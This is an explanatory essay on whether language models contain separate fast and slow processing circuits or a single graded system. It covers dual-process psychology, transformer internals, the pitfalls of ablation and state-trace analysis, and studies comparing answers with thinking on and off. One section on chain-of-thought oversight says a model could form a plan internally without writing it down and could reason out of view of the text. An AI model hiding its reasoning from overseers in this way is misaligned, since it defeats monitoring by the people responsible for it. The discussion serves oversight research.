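# Whether language models contain separate fast and slow circuits or a single graded system

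## What fast and slow mean in a mind and in a language model

Psychologists have long divided human thinking into a fast, automatic kind that takes little effort and a slow, deliberate kind. Theories based on this division are called dual-process theories. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show a difference that looks similar from the outside. The same model can answer a question immediately or write several paragraphs of reasoning first, and the two answers sometimes differ. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to this difference is an open question. A model might contain separate circuits for fast and deliberate processing, where a circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Or a single system might do both, with differences only of degree.

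In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? People new to the puzzle nearly always think of 10 cents first. Sotala, in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh's (2018) observation that no experimental manipulation has made people start from any other answer, such as 8 or 13 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, since the bat then costs $1.05 and the two together cost $1.10.

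A language model might answer the puzzle with 10 cents when told to reply with only a number, and with 5 cents when told to write out its reasoning first. (With this exact wording, a model may well answer 5 cents both times, since the puzzle and its solution appear often in the text that models train on. Changing the objects and prices gives a fairer test.) The network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both runs. The written reasoning could have used parts of the network that were idle in the first run, or it could have given the same parts more attempts at the problem.

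### Type 1 and Type 2 in people

Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for what about a dozen theories had in common, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous. Stanovich has since dropped them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, because the older labels suggest that exactly two brain systems are responsible, which neither psychologist believes. Type 1 processing is especially varied and includes inborn modules, some regulation of emotion, conditioning, and skills that have become automatic through practice.

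By their definition, a Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger occurs. It makes minimal demands on working memory, the limited store in which a person briefly holds and manipulates information. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from a belief. In Sotala's example, someone sees an apple in a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone, while still believing that the apple is in the tree.

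In this version of the theory, the familiar contrasts (fast against slow, unconscious against conscious, associative against rule-based, biased against correct) are only correlates of the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Evans considers it a fallacy to assume that a fast process must be Type 1, or that Type 1 processes cause all errors. This matters when applying the theory to machines, where speed and accuracy are the easiest things to measure.

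Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two types of processing interact. Evans and Stanovich hold that Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and that Type 2 processing may or may not then intervene. In the puzzle, people would first think of 10 cents, and some would then check it. In Steven Sloman's rival account, both types run in parallel and compete when they conflict. Either arrangement could have a counterpart in a neural network, and the two counterparts would look different.

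Much of the human evidence comes from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In experiments published in 1983 by Evans and two colleagues, participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Both logic and belief therefore affect the judgement, but Evans and Stanovich concede that a single process could combine the two influences. They put more weight on the finding that belief bias rises and logical accuracy falls when participants face a time limit or have to hold something else in memory. If the extra burden only made the task harder, people should start guessing, and random guesses would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. Brain imaging also shows that different regions are active when people answer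 by belief and when they answer by reasoning.

### Two clusters, or two systems

In *The magical number two, plus or minus* (2009), the philosopher Richard Samuels distinguished two claims that are often made together. Sorensen describes both in *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (2016), a thesis against dual-process theory. The dual-cluster thesis is that the properties of mental processes come in two clusters, so a process that is unconscious, for example, will probably also be fast and associative. The dual-systems thesis adds that a distinct mechanism, or set of mechanisms, explains each cluster. One can accept the first thesis and stay neutral about the second.

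For language models, the most useful point in the psychological literature is probably that a single mechanism could produce two distinct clusters of behavior. A model's direct answers might be short, confident and prone to one sort of error, while its reasoned answers are long and mostly right. The same mechanism could produce both, running once for a direct answer and three hundred times for a reasoned one.

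Samuels also named the crossover problem, in which some processes have properties from both lists. For example, people judge the size of the number an Arabic numeral represents in about 200 milliseconds, and they do so automatically, even when the task does not require it. But written numerals are a recent invention, and recent origin is on the Type 2 list. A theorist can handle a few such cases by removing a property from the list, but if most of the properties crossed over, there would be no clusters left to explain.

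Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Their main complaint is that the supposed properties of each system do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh give the example of a skilled typist, who does not consciously monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without intending to. On their analysis, the first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is also mixed, because people cannot control which number comes to mind, but no number comes to mind unless they mean to solve the problem. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) point out that six two-way distinctions give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, of which only two would ever occur if the properties were perfectly aligned.

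Defenders of dual-process theory reply that the features don't need to align perfectly. The theory needs only one property that sorts processes cleanly into two kinds, and Evans and Stanovich propose dependence on working memory. *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys, Evans and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, likewise argues that a theory can rest on a single dichotomy, so showing that the features on long lists don't always occur together does not refute it.

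Other critics deny that there are two kinds of thinking. Osman (2004) argued that one system could produce the different forms of reasoning, because the representations it works with vary by degree. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer proposed that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and that one theory of rule-following covers both. Evans and Stanovich replied to Osman by distinguishing types from modes. Modes are styles of Type 2 thinking that range continuously from careful to casual, and a continuum within one type is no evidence against there being two. They replied to the argument about rules by pointing out that any process a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense, so rule-following doesn't show whether there is one mechanism or several. This second reply seems right, and it applies fully to a neural network, where everything is arithmetic on the same kind of numbers.

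The reply to Osman is weaker. Type 1 processes make "minimal" demands on working memory and Type 2 processes make heavy ones, which sound like two regions of one scale unless something separates them. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary printed alongside the 2013 paper, argues that the model Evans and Stanovich end up with is similar to the single-process theory they set out to oppose. Psychologists have not settled the matter, so there is no finished theory to look for in machines. Their work does offer the distinction between clusters and systems, and it suggests looking for a store of intermediate results and processes that depend on it.

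### What a transformer does for each token

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers.

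A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that if x is the vector on entering a layer, the vector on leaving it is

x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block).

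This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software around the network uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one.

A standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, whereas a person can spend longer on a harder problem. GPT-3, for example, uses 96 layers to predict the token after "2 + 2 =" and the same 96 for the token after "17 × 24 =". We therefore can't infer what kind of processing happened in a single pass from how long it took.

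A language model can do more sequential computation only by writing more tokens. An attention head in layer 40 can read from earlier positions only what the first 39 layers computed there. Within the network, information moves forward along the text and up through the layers, never back down. In a 96-layer model, the first token of the answer can therefore depend on at most 96 sequential layers of computation, however long the prompt is. Writing a token extends this limit because the model feeds the token back into the first layer. After 200 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps could in principle run through about 200 × 96 layers.

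But a written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), a small fraction of what an internal vector of 12,288 numbers can hold. Attention also lets later tokens draw directly on the vectors of earlier ones, so some of the information passed between steps never appears in the text. This information has to move up through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many times it can be passed on this way.

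A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Users first got it by asking for it in the prompt. Developers now train many models to produce it at length, and often offer it as a thinking mode that can be turned on or off. The same weights can often run with the mode on or off. This is convenient for experiments, because any difference between the two settings must come from how the network runs and the text it runs on, not from different weights.

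### Three places to look for the difference

Writers on AI do not all use the labels System 1 and System 2 for the same things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for engineers, calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama System 2 machines because they generate text token by token. Its System 1 models are separate products that map an input to a decision in one forward pass or a few. By this definition, a chatbot that immediately answers "10 cents" is still a System 2 machine, but someone comparing a chatbot's direct answers with its reasoned ones would call the same reply System 1. Neither usage is wrong, but evidence about one has little bearing on the other. Within a single language model, the difference between fast and slow could lie in at least three places.

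The most visible distinction between fast and slow in a language model is between answering directly and writing a chain of thought. An experimenter can count tokens, compare answers, and edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. All the layers run in both cases, so a gap in accuracy alone does not show which components produced the answers.

Fast and slow processing could also correspond to earlier and later layers within a single forward pass. In the bat-and-ball case, the residual stream might favour "10" halfway through the layers and "5" by the end, with the later layers correcting the earlier answer. That would resemble Evans and Stanovich's account, in which slower reasoning can intervene to override a default answer. It would not be enough to establish two systems, however, because layers always run in sequence, and an answer that changes gradually over forty layers fits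 a continuum at least as well. Evidence for two systems would also have to show where the boundary between them lies.

Several routes could instead run in parallel within one pass. One set of components might raise the score of "10" because the prompt contains $1.10 and $1, while another set works out the difference and halves it. All components add to the same residual stream, so the final score would reflect both. This is closer to Sloman's account, in which the systems compete in parallel, and it is the most literal sense of "separate circuits".

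Fast processing can mean producing an answer without written intermediate steps, or producing it by a short, well-practised internal route. Slow processing means producing an answer through intermediate results, either written as text or computed inside the network. A model can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. For example, it may write a long chain of thought but produce each token by a short, memorised route, or it may answer at once after computing an intermediate result internally.

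### Four accounts

On the separate-circuits account, fast and slow processing run on largely different components, and damage to one set can leave the other working. The account follows one interpretation of brain-imaging studies, that intuitive and reasoned answers come from different regions. Evans and Stanovich similarly write that two true types of process imply distinct cognitive and neurological systems, though they allow for many systems behind each type. In a language model, this would mean that some attention heads and MLP blocks serve quick recall while others serve multi-step inference. Researchers can test this by disabling components and measuring which ability suffers, though the method has pitfalls.

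On the graded account, a single system produces both fast and slow answers. Answers may differ in how many layers and tokens they need and in how strong their representations are, but no boundary separates the fast ones from the slow ones. The closest precursor is Osman's single-system theory. On this view, easy and hard questions can still look different inside the network, but questions of medium difficulty fill the gap between them.

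The reuse account comes from Sotala, who starts from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing as processing that uses working memory. On this account, Type 2 arithmetic is a string of Type 1 steps, with working memory carrying the results between them. To solve 17 × 24, Kahneman's example of a System 2 task, a person might first note that 10 × 24 is 240, a step that feels about as automatic as 2 + 2. They then hold the 240 in mind, get 168 for 7 × 24, and add the two to reach 408. Sotala goes through ten of Kahneman's examples of System 2 activity to show that arithmetic is not a special case. For instance, Sotala describes counting the letter "a" on a page as automatic recognition of the letter plus a counter in working memory.

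Sotala grants that some parts serve only Type 2 processing, such as the memory store and the rules for choosing which Type 1 process to trigger next, but these parts can do nothing without Type 1 processes to supply and transform the store's contents. Sotala was writing about people, but the description closely fits a transformer that writes a chain of thought, with the forward pass as the automatic step and the text as the memory. The same could hold within a single pass if earlier layers leave results in the residual stream for later layers to use. It would count against the reuse account if slow processing needed extensive machinery that fast processing never uses.

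On the many-mechanisms account, a language model contains many small mechanisms rather than one system or two. Its supporters on LessWrong describe the model as a "bag of heuristics", where each heuristic is a simple function learned from the training data, such as looking up a fact or shifting a letter one place along the alphabet. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Enough of them chained together can produce behaviour that looks like general reasoning. The account also has a precedent in psychology, where Evans, quoted by Sotala, compares Type 2 systems to ad hoc committees that form for one problem and disband afterwards.

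Supporters of this account admit that an unlimited bag of heuristics can reproduce anything, which is a weakness. One critic on the forum asked for numerical limits, perhaps that each heuristic depends on fewer than five below it, or does fewer than five different jobs across all the text a model processes. Without some such limit, the account predicts nothing. The same critic added that a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. Still, the account raises a real possibility that the other three tend to obscure, which is that the components behind arithmetic might have nothing to do with those behind logical deduction, even though both tasks count as slow.

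Some of these accounts are compatible. A model could hold thousands of narrow mechanisms and reason slowly by chaining them through its own text, in which case the many-mechanisms and reuse accounts would both be true. Other combinations are harder to reconcile. If slow processing consists of fast steps, disabling the fast mechanisms should disrupt both kinds of processing, whereas slow processing should keep working if the two rely on independent sets of circuits.

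### What written reasoning lets an overseer see

The answer affects how well developers and safety researchers can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought for signs that it is planning something it should not. They can see only the reasoning that passes through the text. If hard problems force a model to store its intermediate results in writing, the text will show much of the work on the problems where supervision matters most. But a model that can carry out several steps within its forward passes could form a plan without writing any of it down, and its written reasoning might come after the decision it is supposed to explain. People can do the same in the Wason selection task, a classic card-choosing task. Many participants pick the cards that the rule mentions, and Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which they then justify the choice by appeal to logic. The reuse account only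 partly resolves this concern, because the store of intermediate results could be internal. One candidate is the J-space, the part of a model's activations tied to words it is poised to say. A model that kept its working there could reason slowly, in the full sense, without showing that reasoning in the text.

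## What each account predicts, and how a dissociation can mislead

The four accounts make claims about a model's internals, which researchers examine in four main ways. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They can add a steering vector, a direction in the activations that changes the model's behaviour. They can ablate a component, by removing it or setting its output to zero, and see which tasks the model does worse on. Or they can trace the circuits for two tasks and count the components they share. The predictions below apply whether "fast" means answering without written steps or answering by a short, well-practised internal route.

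| Method | Separate circuits | Graded | Reuse | Many mechanisms | Fits several accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing | Scores fall into two groups, with few between | Scores vary smoothly with difficulty | Each slow step looks like a fast answer, plus stored results | A probe trained on one slow task fails on others | A probe tells fast runs from slow ones |
| Steering | One direction switches between two kinds of processing | The effect grows steadily with the size of the push | The push changes how many steps the model takes, not how it takes them | The push works on some tasks only | The model writes more, or answers more carefully |
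| Ablation | Some parts serve only fast tasks and others only slow ones, whatever the subject | Parts range from mostly fast to mostly slow, with no gap | Damage to fast parts harms slow tasks too; damage to storage harms only slow ones | Damage harms particular tasks, fast or slow | One ablation harms reasoning more than recall |
| Circuit overlap | High among fast tasks and among slow tasks, low between the two | Falls gradually as tasks differ more in difficulty | The slow circuit contains most of the fast one | Depends on subject matter, not speed | The two circuits partly overlap |

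The results in the last column are the easiest to get and to overinterpret. For example, the probe that tells fast runs from slow ones could succeed even if the model has no boundary between them. Suppose questions vary smoothly in how much computation they need, from 0 to 1, and an experimenter labels everything above 0.5 "slow". A probe that measures this quantity perfectly will sort every question correctly. The result would support separate circuits only if questions of medium difficulty got scores near 0 or 1.

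A probe can also find a quantity that the model doesn't use where one would expect it to. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to give one digit of a number rewritten in another base. The textbook method divides the number by the base raised to the power of the digit's position, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by the base. Probes could accurately read the rounded quotient from the activations at the digit-position token (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect), so it looked as though the model was following these steps.

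Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer tokens read from that position with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the quotient had travelled along this route, using a prompt with a different number or base should have changed the answer, but it never did. Using a prompt with a different digit position changed the answer to match in 99.84% of cases. The route carried the digit position and apparently nothing else that affected the answer. This was one route in a small network trained on a single task, but a probe that finds intermediate results inside a chatbot also leaves open whether the chatbot uses them to produce its answer.

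Steering has a different weakness, which is that a smooth change inside the model can produce a sudden switch in the text. The software picks each token by comparing scores, so steadily stronger steering can leave the text unchanged for a while and then make the model write out a long solution.

### Single and double dissociations

Ablation looks more decisive, and its logic comes from the study of brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage harms one task and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which different damage harms the second task and spares the first. For example, one patient might be unable to read abstract words such as "truth" but still read concrete ones such as "table", and another might show the reverse.

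A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate circuits because two tasks can draw on the same resource in different amounts. Suppose a model has ten places to hold intermediate results, and a recall question needs two of them while a reasoning problem needs eight. If an ablation disables three places, the remaining seven are enough for recall but not for reasoning, even though both tasks use the same set of places. In general, damage to a shared resource impairs the more demanding task first, so an ablation that harms reasoning and spares recall fits the graded and reuse accounts as well as it fits separate circuits.

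The opposite result, in which an ablation destroyed fast answers but left slow reasoning on the same material intact, would be more informative because it would count against the reuse account. This is why a double dissociation seems much stronger than a single one, though even a double dissociation doesn't establish two separate sets of components.

### A double dissociation from a continuum

In an invented example, a model has 100 attention heads, numbered 0 to 99. Head i has an importance of 1 − i/99 for recall and i/99 for reasoning, and the effects of removing several heads add up. Head 0 matters only for recall, head 99 matters only for reasoning, and the rest lie at even steps between them. The total importance is 50 for each task.

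Removing heads 0 to 14 takes away 13.94 of the 50 units for recall (27.9%) and 1.06 of the 50 for reasoning (2.1%). Removing heads 85 to 99 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, even though the model has no boundary between recall heads and reasoning heads. The table compares this model with one that has a boundary, where heads 0 to 49 contribute only to recall, heads 50 to 99 contribute only to reasoning, and all heads in a pool contribute equally.

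| Heads removed | Continuum: recall lost | Continuum: reasoning lost | Two pools: recall lost | Two pools: reasoning lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 14 | 27.9% | 2.1% | 30% | 0% |
| 20 to 34 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 30% | 0% |
| 43 to 57 | 14.8% | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| 85 to 99 | 2.1% | 27.9% | 0% | 30% |
| 50 alone | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 2% |

An experimenter who tested only the heads at the two ends would get almost the same results from both models. Removing heads 43 to 57 as a group doesn't distinguish the models either, because it lowers performance on each task by about 15% in both. In the two-pool model, this happens because the group happens to contain seven recall heads and eight reasoning heads. Removing head 50 by itself does distinguish the models, because that head contributes to both tasks on the continuum but to only one in the two-pool model.

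The experimenter therefore has to measure every head's selectivity, the share of its effect that falls on reasoning, and look at the whole distribution. Two pools would produce clusters of heads near 0 and 1 with few in between, whereas a continuum would spread the heads evenly across that range.

Real measurements will be messier, because removing one head out of hundreds may change accuracy by less than the noise, and a head that does almost nothing for either task can get any selectivity score by chance. Heads can also compensate for one another, in which case the effect of removing several isn't the sum of their individual effects. No one has set how many intermediate heads would rule out two pools. Sorensen had the same problem with human thinking. He counted properties as strongly correlated if they occurred together more than 80% of the time, and he admitted that the figure was arbitrary.

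### Dissociations in older neural networks

Psychologists found versions of this problem decades ago in small artificial networks. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that pronounced words via their meanings and had no separate modules for different kinds of word. Damaging the network could still produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

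*Commentary on Thomas* explains why cutting different connections in Plaut's network affected different kinds of words. The network had feed-forward connections, which led from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections, through which activity could feed back. Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones, so concrete words made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Cutting feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, while cutting recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

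The network did have two parts with different jobs, as a defender of modules could fairly point out. But someone using the standard inference would have wrongly concluded that one part's job was reading concrete words and the other's was reading abstract words. Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size and found that damage to either set of connections could produce either kind of deficit. A single patient or ablation might therefore show a deficit that is unusual for lesions of that size.

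Chance variation alone can produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with one route and one mechanism, and argued that these were the expected tails of a bell curve. For example, if random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two losses is normally distributed, then about 23 of 1,000 lesions will harm the first task more than the second by over two standard deviations, and about 23 will do the opposite. Researchers who search a language model for its most selective heads are looking in those tails.

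Dissociations can still be useful evidence. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, but thinks researchers should weigh each result on its merits, alongside other experiments and computational models. Some single dissociations are informative because certain networks have difficulty reproducing them.

### Automatic and controlled processing in the Stroop network

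A network can contain two separate routes, one apparently automatic and one apparently controlled, that work in the same way. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built such a network to explain the Stroop effect. When people see the word GREEN printed in red ink, they read the word as quickly as usual but take about 100 milliseconds longer to name the ink colour than they would for a row of red Xs. The usual explanation was that reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled.

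The network had one pathway for words and one for ink colours, both leading to the same output units. Each task also had a unit that made its pathway more responsive. The pathways used identical mechanisms, but Cohen and his coauthors trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, which gave the word pathway stronger connections. With attention directed elsewhere, a word still activated its unit in the middle layer to 0.20, compared with 0.14 for a colour, and the word's onward connections were also stronger. Enough of the word's signal reached the output to slow colour naming, while unattended colours had almost no effect on reading.

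An experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) had already suggested that automaticity comes in degrees. They taught people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. At first, the ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the ink colour. By the usual tests, colour naming was therefore automatic compared with this unfamiliar task, although it counts as controlled compared with reading. After 20 days of practice, the interference had reversed.

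The Stroop network supports a graded view of automaticity ("fast" here means a well-practised internal route), yet a test for separate circuits would also find them. The network has one pathway for reading words and another for naming colours, and removing either would leave the other task intact. The pathways are divided by subject matter, and enough extra practice with colours could change which is faster. An experimenter who had only these two tasks might still report a fast circuit and a slow circuit. A dissociation between one fast task and one slow task can't distinguish a division by subject matter from a general division between fast and slow. That requires several tasks of each kind, on varied subjects.

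### Drawing and reading a state-trace plot

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce a double dissociation. This can happen because test scores have a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a model's capacity runs from 0 to 100. Recall improves as capacity rises from 0 to 50 and is perfect from then on. Reasoning stays at zero until capacity reaches 50, then improves. An ablation that lowers a large model's capacity from 100 to 50 harms only reasoning, and one that lowers a small model's capacity from 50 to 0 harms only recall.

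Dunn and Kirsner proposed to look instead for what they called a reversed association, which is any relation between two tasks that is not monotonic. In a monotonic relation, the score on one task never moves in the opposite direction to the score on the other. (A relation that always runs in opposite directions also counts as monotonic, though it is less relevant here.) State-trace analysis turns this into a graph:

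1. Put accuracy on one task, such as recall, on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the other, such as reasoning, on the vertical axis.
2. Test the model in several conditions, for instance intact and after ablations of various places and sizes, and draw one dot for each condition.
3. Ask whether a line that never goes down as it moves to the right could pass through all the dots, allowing for measurement error.

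If a single rising line can join all the dots, one underlying quantity is enough to explain the scores. If the dots reliably depart from any such line, for instance because one condition beats another on recall but loses to it on reasoning, one quantity is not enough. The capacity example gives dots at (100, 100), (100, 0) and (0, 0), which a rising line can join, so the apparent double dissociation disappears. The method assumes only that scores never fall as the underlying quantity rises. The usual statistical tests for an interaction assume that scores rise in proportion to that quantity, which can't be right near 0% or 100%.

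*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied the method to nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as experimental evidence for two types of reasoning. One of these papers reported the effect of a time limit on belief bias. Participants judged four kinds of argument (valid or invalid, with believable or unbelievable conclusions). The four dots lay very close to one rising line when judgements made with a time limit were plotted against those made without one, so a single sense of how strong an argument seems could have produced the results.

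Across all nine papers, at most 6 of 16 tests gave results that needed more than one quantity to explain them. Most of the papers didn't report how much participants varied, and those six results depend on assuming a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation is assumed to be 0.20, which is closer to the values in similar experiments, none of the 16 tests needs more than one quantity.

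Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, used an extension of the method to compare specific models. Participants judged arguments either as deductions (does the conclusion have to follow?) or as inductions (is it plausible?). The only testable model that fitted all three data sets had one dimension of argument strength and a separate threshold for each kind of judgement. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, ran three experiments and also concluded that a single process could explain both kinds of inference.

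Defenders of multiple systems have not accepted this. F. Gregory Ashby, who argues that people use two systems to learn categories, had already objected to the method. In *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, he argued that single-system and multiple-system models can each produce either kind of plot, so a plot alone provides no information about the number of systems. In *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, Ashby (2019) added that the re-analysis had produced no evidence for or against either view, and that its conclusion in favour of a single system was preordained.

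Ashby seems right about counting systems, and the 2019 paper concedes much of the point. Its test can't measure support for a single process. Some of the experiments may have had too little statistical power to detect a second quantity, especially those with few conditions, such as the time-limit experiment, which had four. And a plot that needs two quantities might reflect a single process with a shifting threshold for saying yes. The paper still shows that much of the best-known experimental evidence for dual-process theory doesn't require two processes, a narrower claim but still a damaging one for the theory.

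In the 100-head example, if accuracy falls in proportion to the importance removed, ablating heads 0 to 14 leaves recall at 72.1% of its original level and reasoning at 97.9%, and ablating heads 85 to 99 swaps the two figures. No rising line passes through both points on the state-trace plot. This correctly rules out a single quantity, but the heads still form a continuum. State-trace analysis can eliminate the simplest graded account, in which everything depends on one shared resource, but it cannot distinguish a smooth range of specialised heads from two separate pools.

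### Controls for a fair test

A fair comparison of fast and slow tasks in a language model requires matching their difficulty. The intact model should score about the same on both, and well below 100%. If it scores 100% on recall and 60% on reasoning, an ablation may damage recall without lowering its score. Equal scores don't guarantee equal sensitivity to damage, so it is safer to include easy and hard versions of both tasks. If an ablation hurts hard recall as much as hard reasoning and spares the easy versions, difficulty is a more likely explanation than separate circuits. Several levels of difficulty also help with a state-trace plot, which needs enough conditions and scores that overlap on at least one task.

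Length and format can produce a dissociation on their own. Suppose an ablation gives every token a 0.2% chance of going wrong, and one wrong token ruins an answer. A three-token answer stays intact 99.4% of the time and a 300-token chain of thought only about 55% of the time, so the ablation appears to target reasoning. An experimenter can match the outputs by asking for one-word answers to both recall and reasoning questions, but this tests only the reasoning that happens inside the network. To test written reasoning, a better comparison is a task that takes 300 tokens but no reasoning, such as copying out a passage before answering a recall question.

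Removing any fifteen heads is likely to do some harm. The experimenter should therefore also remove many random sets of the same size from the same layers, and check that removing the chosen set does more selective damage. Plaut made this comparison with equal lesions. Ablation can also push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so Darade and Thorat went on from deleting information to replacing it with its counterpart from another prompt.

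The last control is to test on tasks that were not used to choose the components. An experimenter might choose recall heads using capital cities and reasoning heads using multiplication, then test both sets on birth dates and logic puzzles. Heads that looked selective by chance should lose most of their selectivity on any new questions. Heads specialized for geography or arithmetic should stay selective on new questions about those subjects but not on other subjects, as the many-mechanisms account predicts. If the ablations still separate fast tasks from slow ones on the new subjects, separate circuits become much more plausible.

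## Behaviour with and without written reasoning

The simplest way to compare fast and slow processing is to have a model answer the same questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. "Fast" here means answering without written steps, except in the experiments on repeated words, where it means using a well-practised internal route. The two sets of answers often differ a good deal, but either one system or two could produce the differences found so far.

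### Tempting errors

Cognitive reflection tests use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models …* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) found that earlier models made intuitive errors and later GPT models did not. The later models may have begun to deliberate or become better at answering immediately, or the puzzles may have appeared in their training data.

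Familiarity certainly seems to matter for people. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave four published puzzles to 471 adults, who chose the tempting answer 34.4% of the time on puzzles that were new to them and 15.7% of the time on puzzles they had seen before. (Some of this gap may exist because people who come across such puzzles are better at them anyway.)

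The same researchers also had language models role-play as people. Each prompt described a person's demographics and personality and gave a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4. For each model and setting, 150 of these personas answered eight puzzles. One puzzle asks for the volume of dirt in a hole that measures 3 feet in every direction. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The table shows how often four of the models gave the tempting answer.

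| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In the first two models, turning thinking off removed most of the tempting errors, the opposite of what dual-process theory would predict. This is probably because the models were role-playing, and a model that reasons first can work out what an unreflective person would say and then say it. The experiment shows that a model can produce a typically "intuitive" error through slow reasoning, so the error alone is not evidence of fast processing. Evans warned against making the same inference about people. Because of the role-play, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes these models worse at puzzles.

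The personas' scores also clustered. In a larger run of Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on, only 20% of the personas got two or three of the four published puzzles right, compared with 73% of people. Most of the rest got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, although the prompts specified five levels of reflection. A switch between two systems could cause this, but so could a single system that treats every level below some threshold as an instruction to answer carelessly and ignores the instruction above that threshold.

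### Stereotyped associations

People often show biases on tests of automatic association that they don't express when asked directly. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a version of these tests written for language models. In one test, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to assign a man's or a woman's name to each. A score of 1 means every word went with the stereotyped name, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every word went the other way. They tested fifteen stereotypes, 50 times each.

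Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.589 with thinking off and 0.181 with it on, a reduction of 69%. The OpenAI scores fell by a similar proportion, from 0.413 for GPT-4.1 to 0.130 for o3, but these are different models and may differ in more than reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 and 0.491) or Llama 3.3 70B (0.462 and 0.461). Apsel and Jones put the largest reduction in any setting at 91%.

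If reasoning replaced automatic association with something more deliberate, it should weaken other associations too. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with words such as "restore" and "cause", which people and models rate as neutral but which tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. Reasoning didn't significantly change these associations in any model. The researchers suggest that reasoning may instead bring in values that the models learned in training, such as avoiding stereotypes.

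These results are only weak evidence against a general switch from association to deliberation. Deliberation would give a reason to avoid pairing women's names with family words, but no obvious reason to avoid pairing "restore" with "peace". A separate slow system that had learned to avoid stereotypes would therefore produce the same results.

### Repeated words

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, looked for two kinds of processing in models that wrote no reasoning at all. They compared seven base models, which have learned only to predict text, with eight instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Each model classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. It met each noun four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Their measure was

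margin = log P(correct label) − log P(incorrect label),

and they defined priming as the increase in this margin since the noun first appeared.

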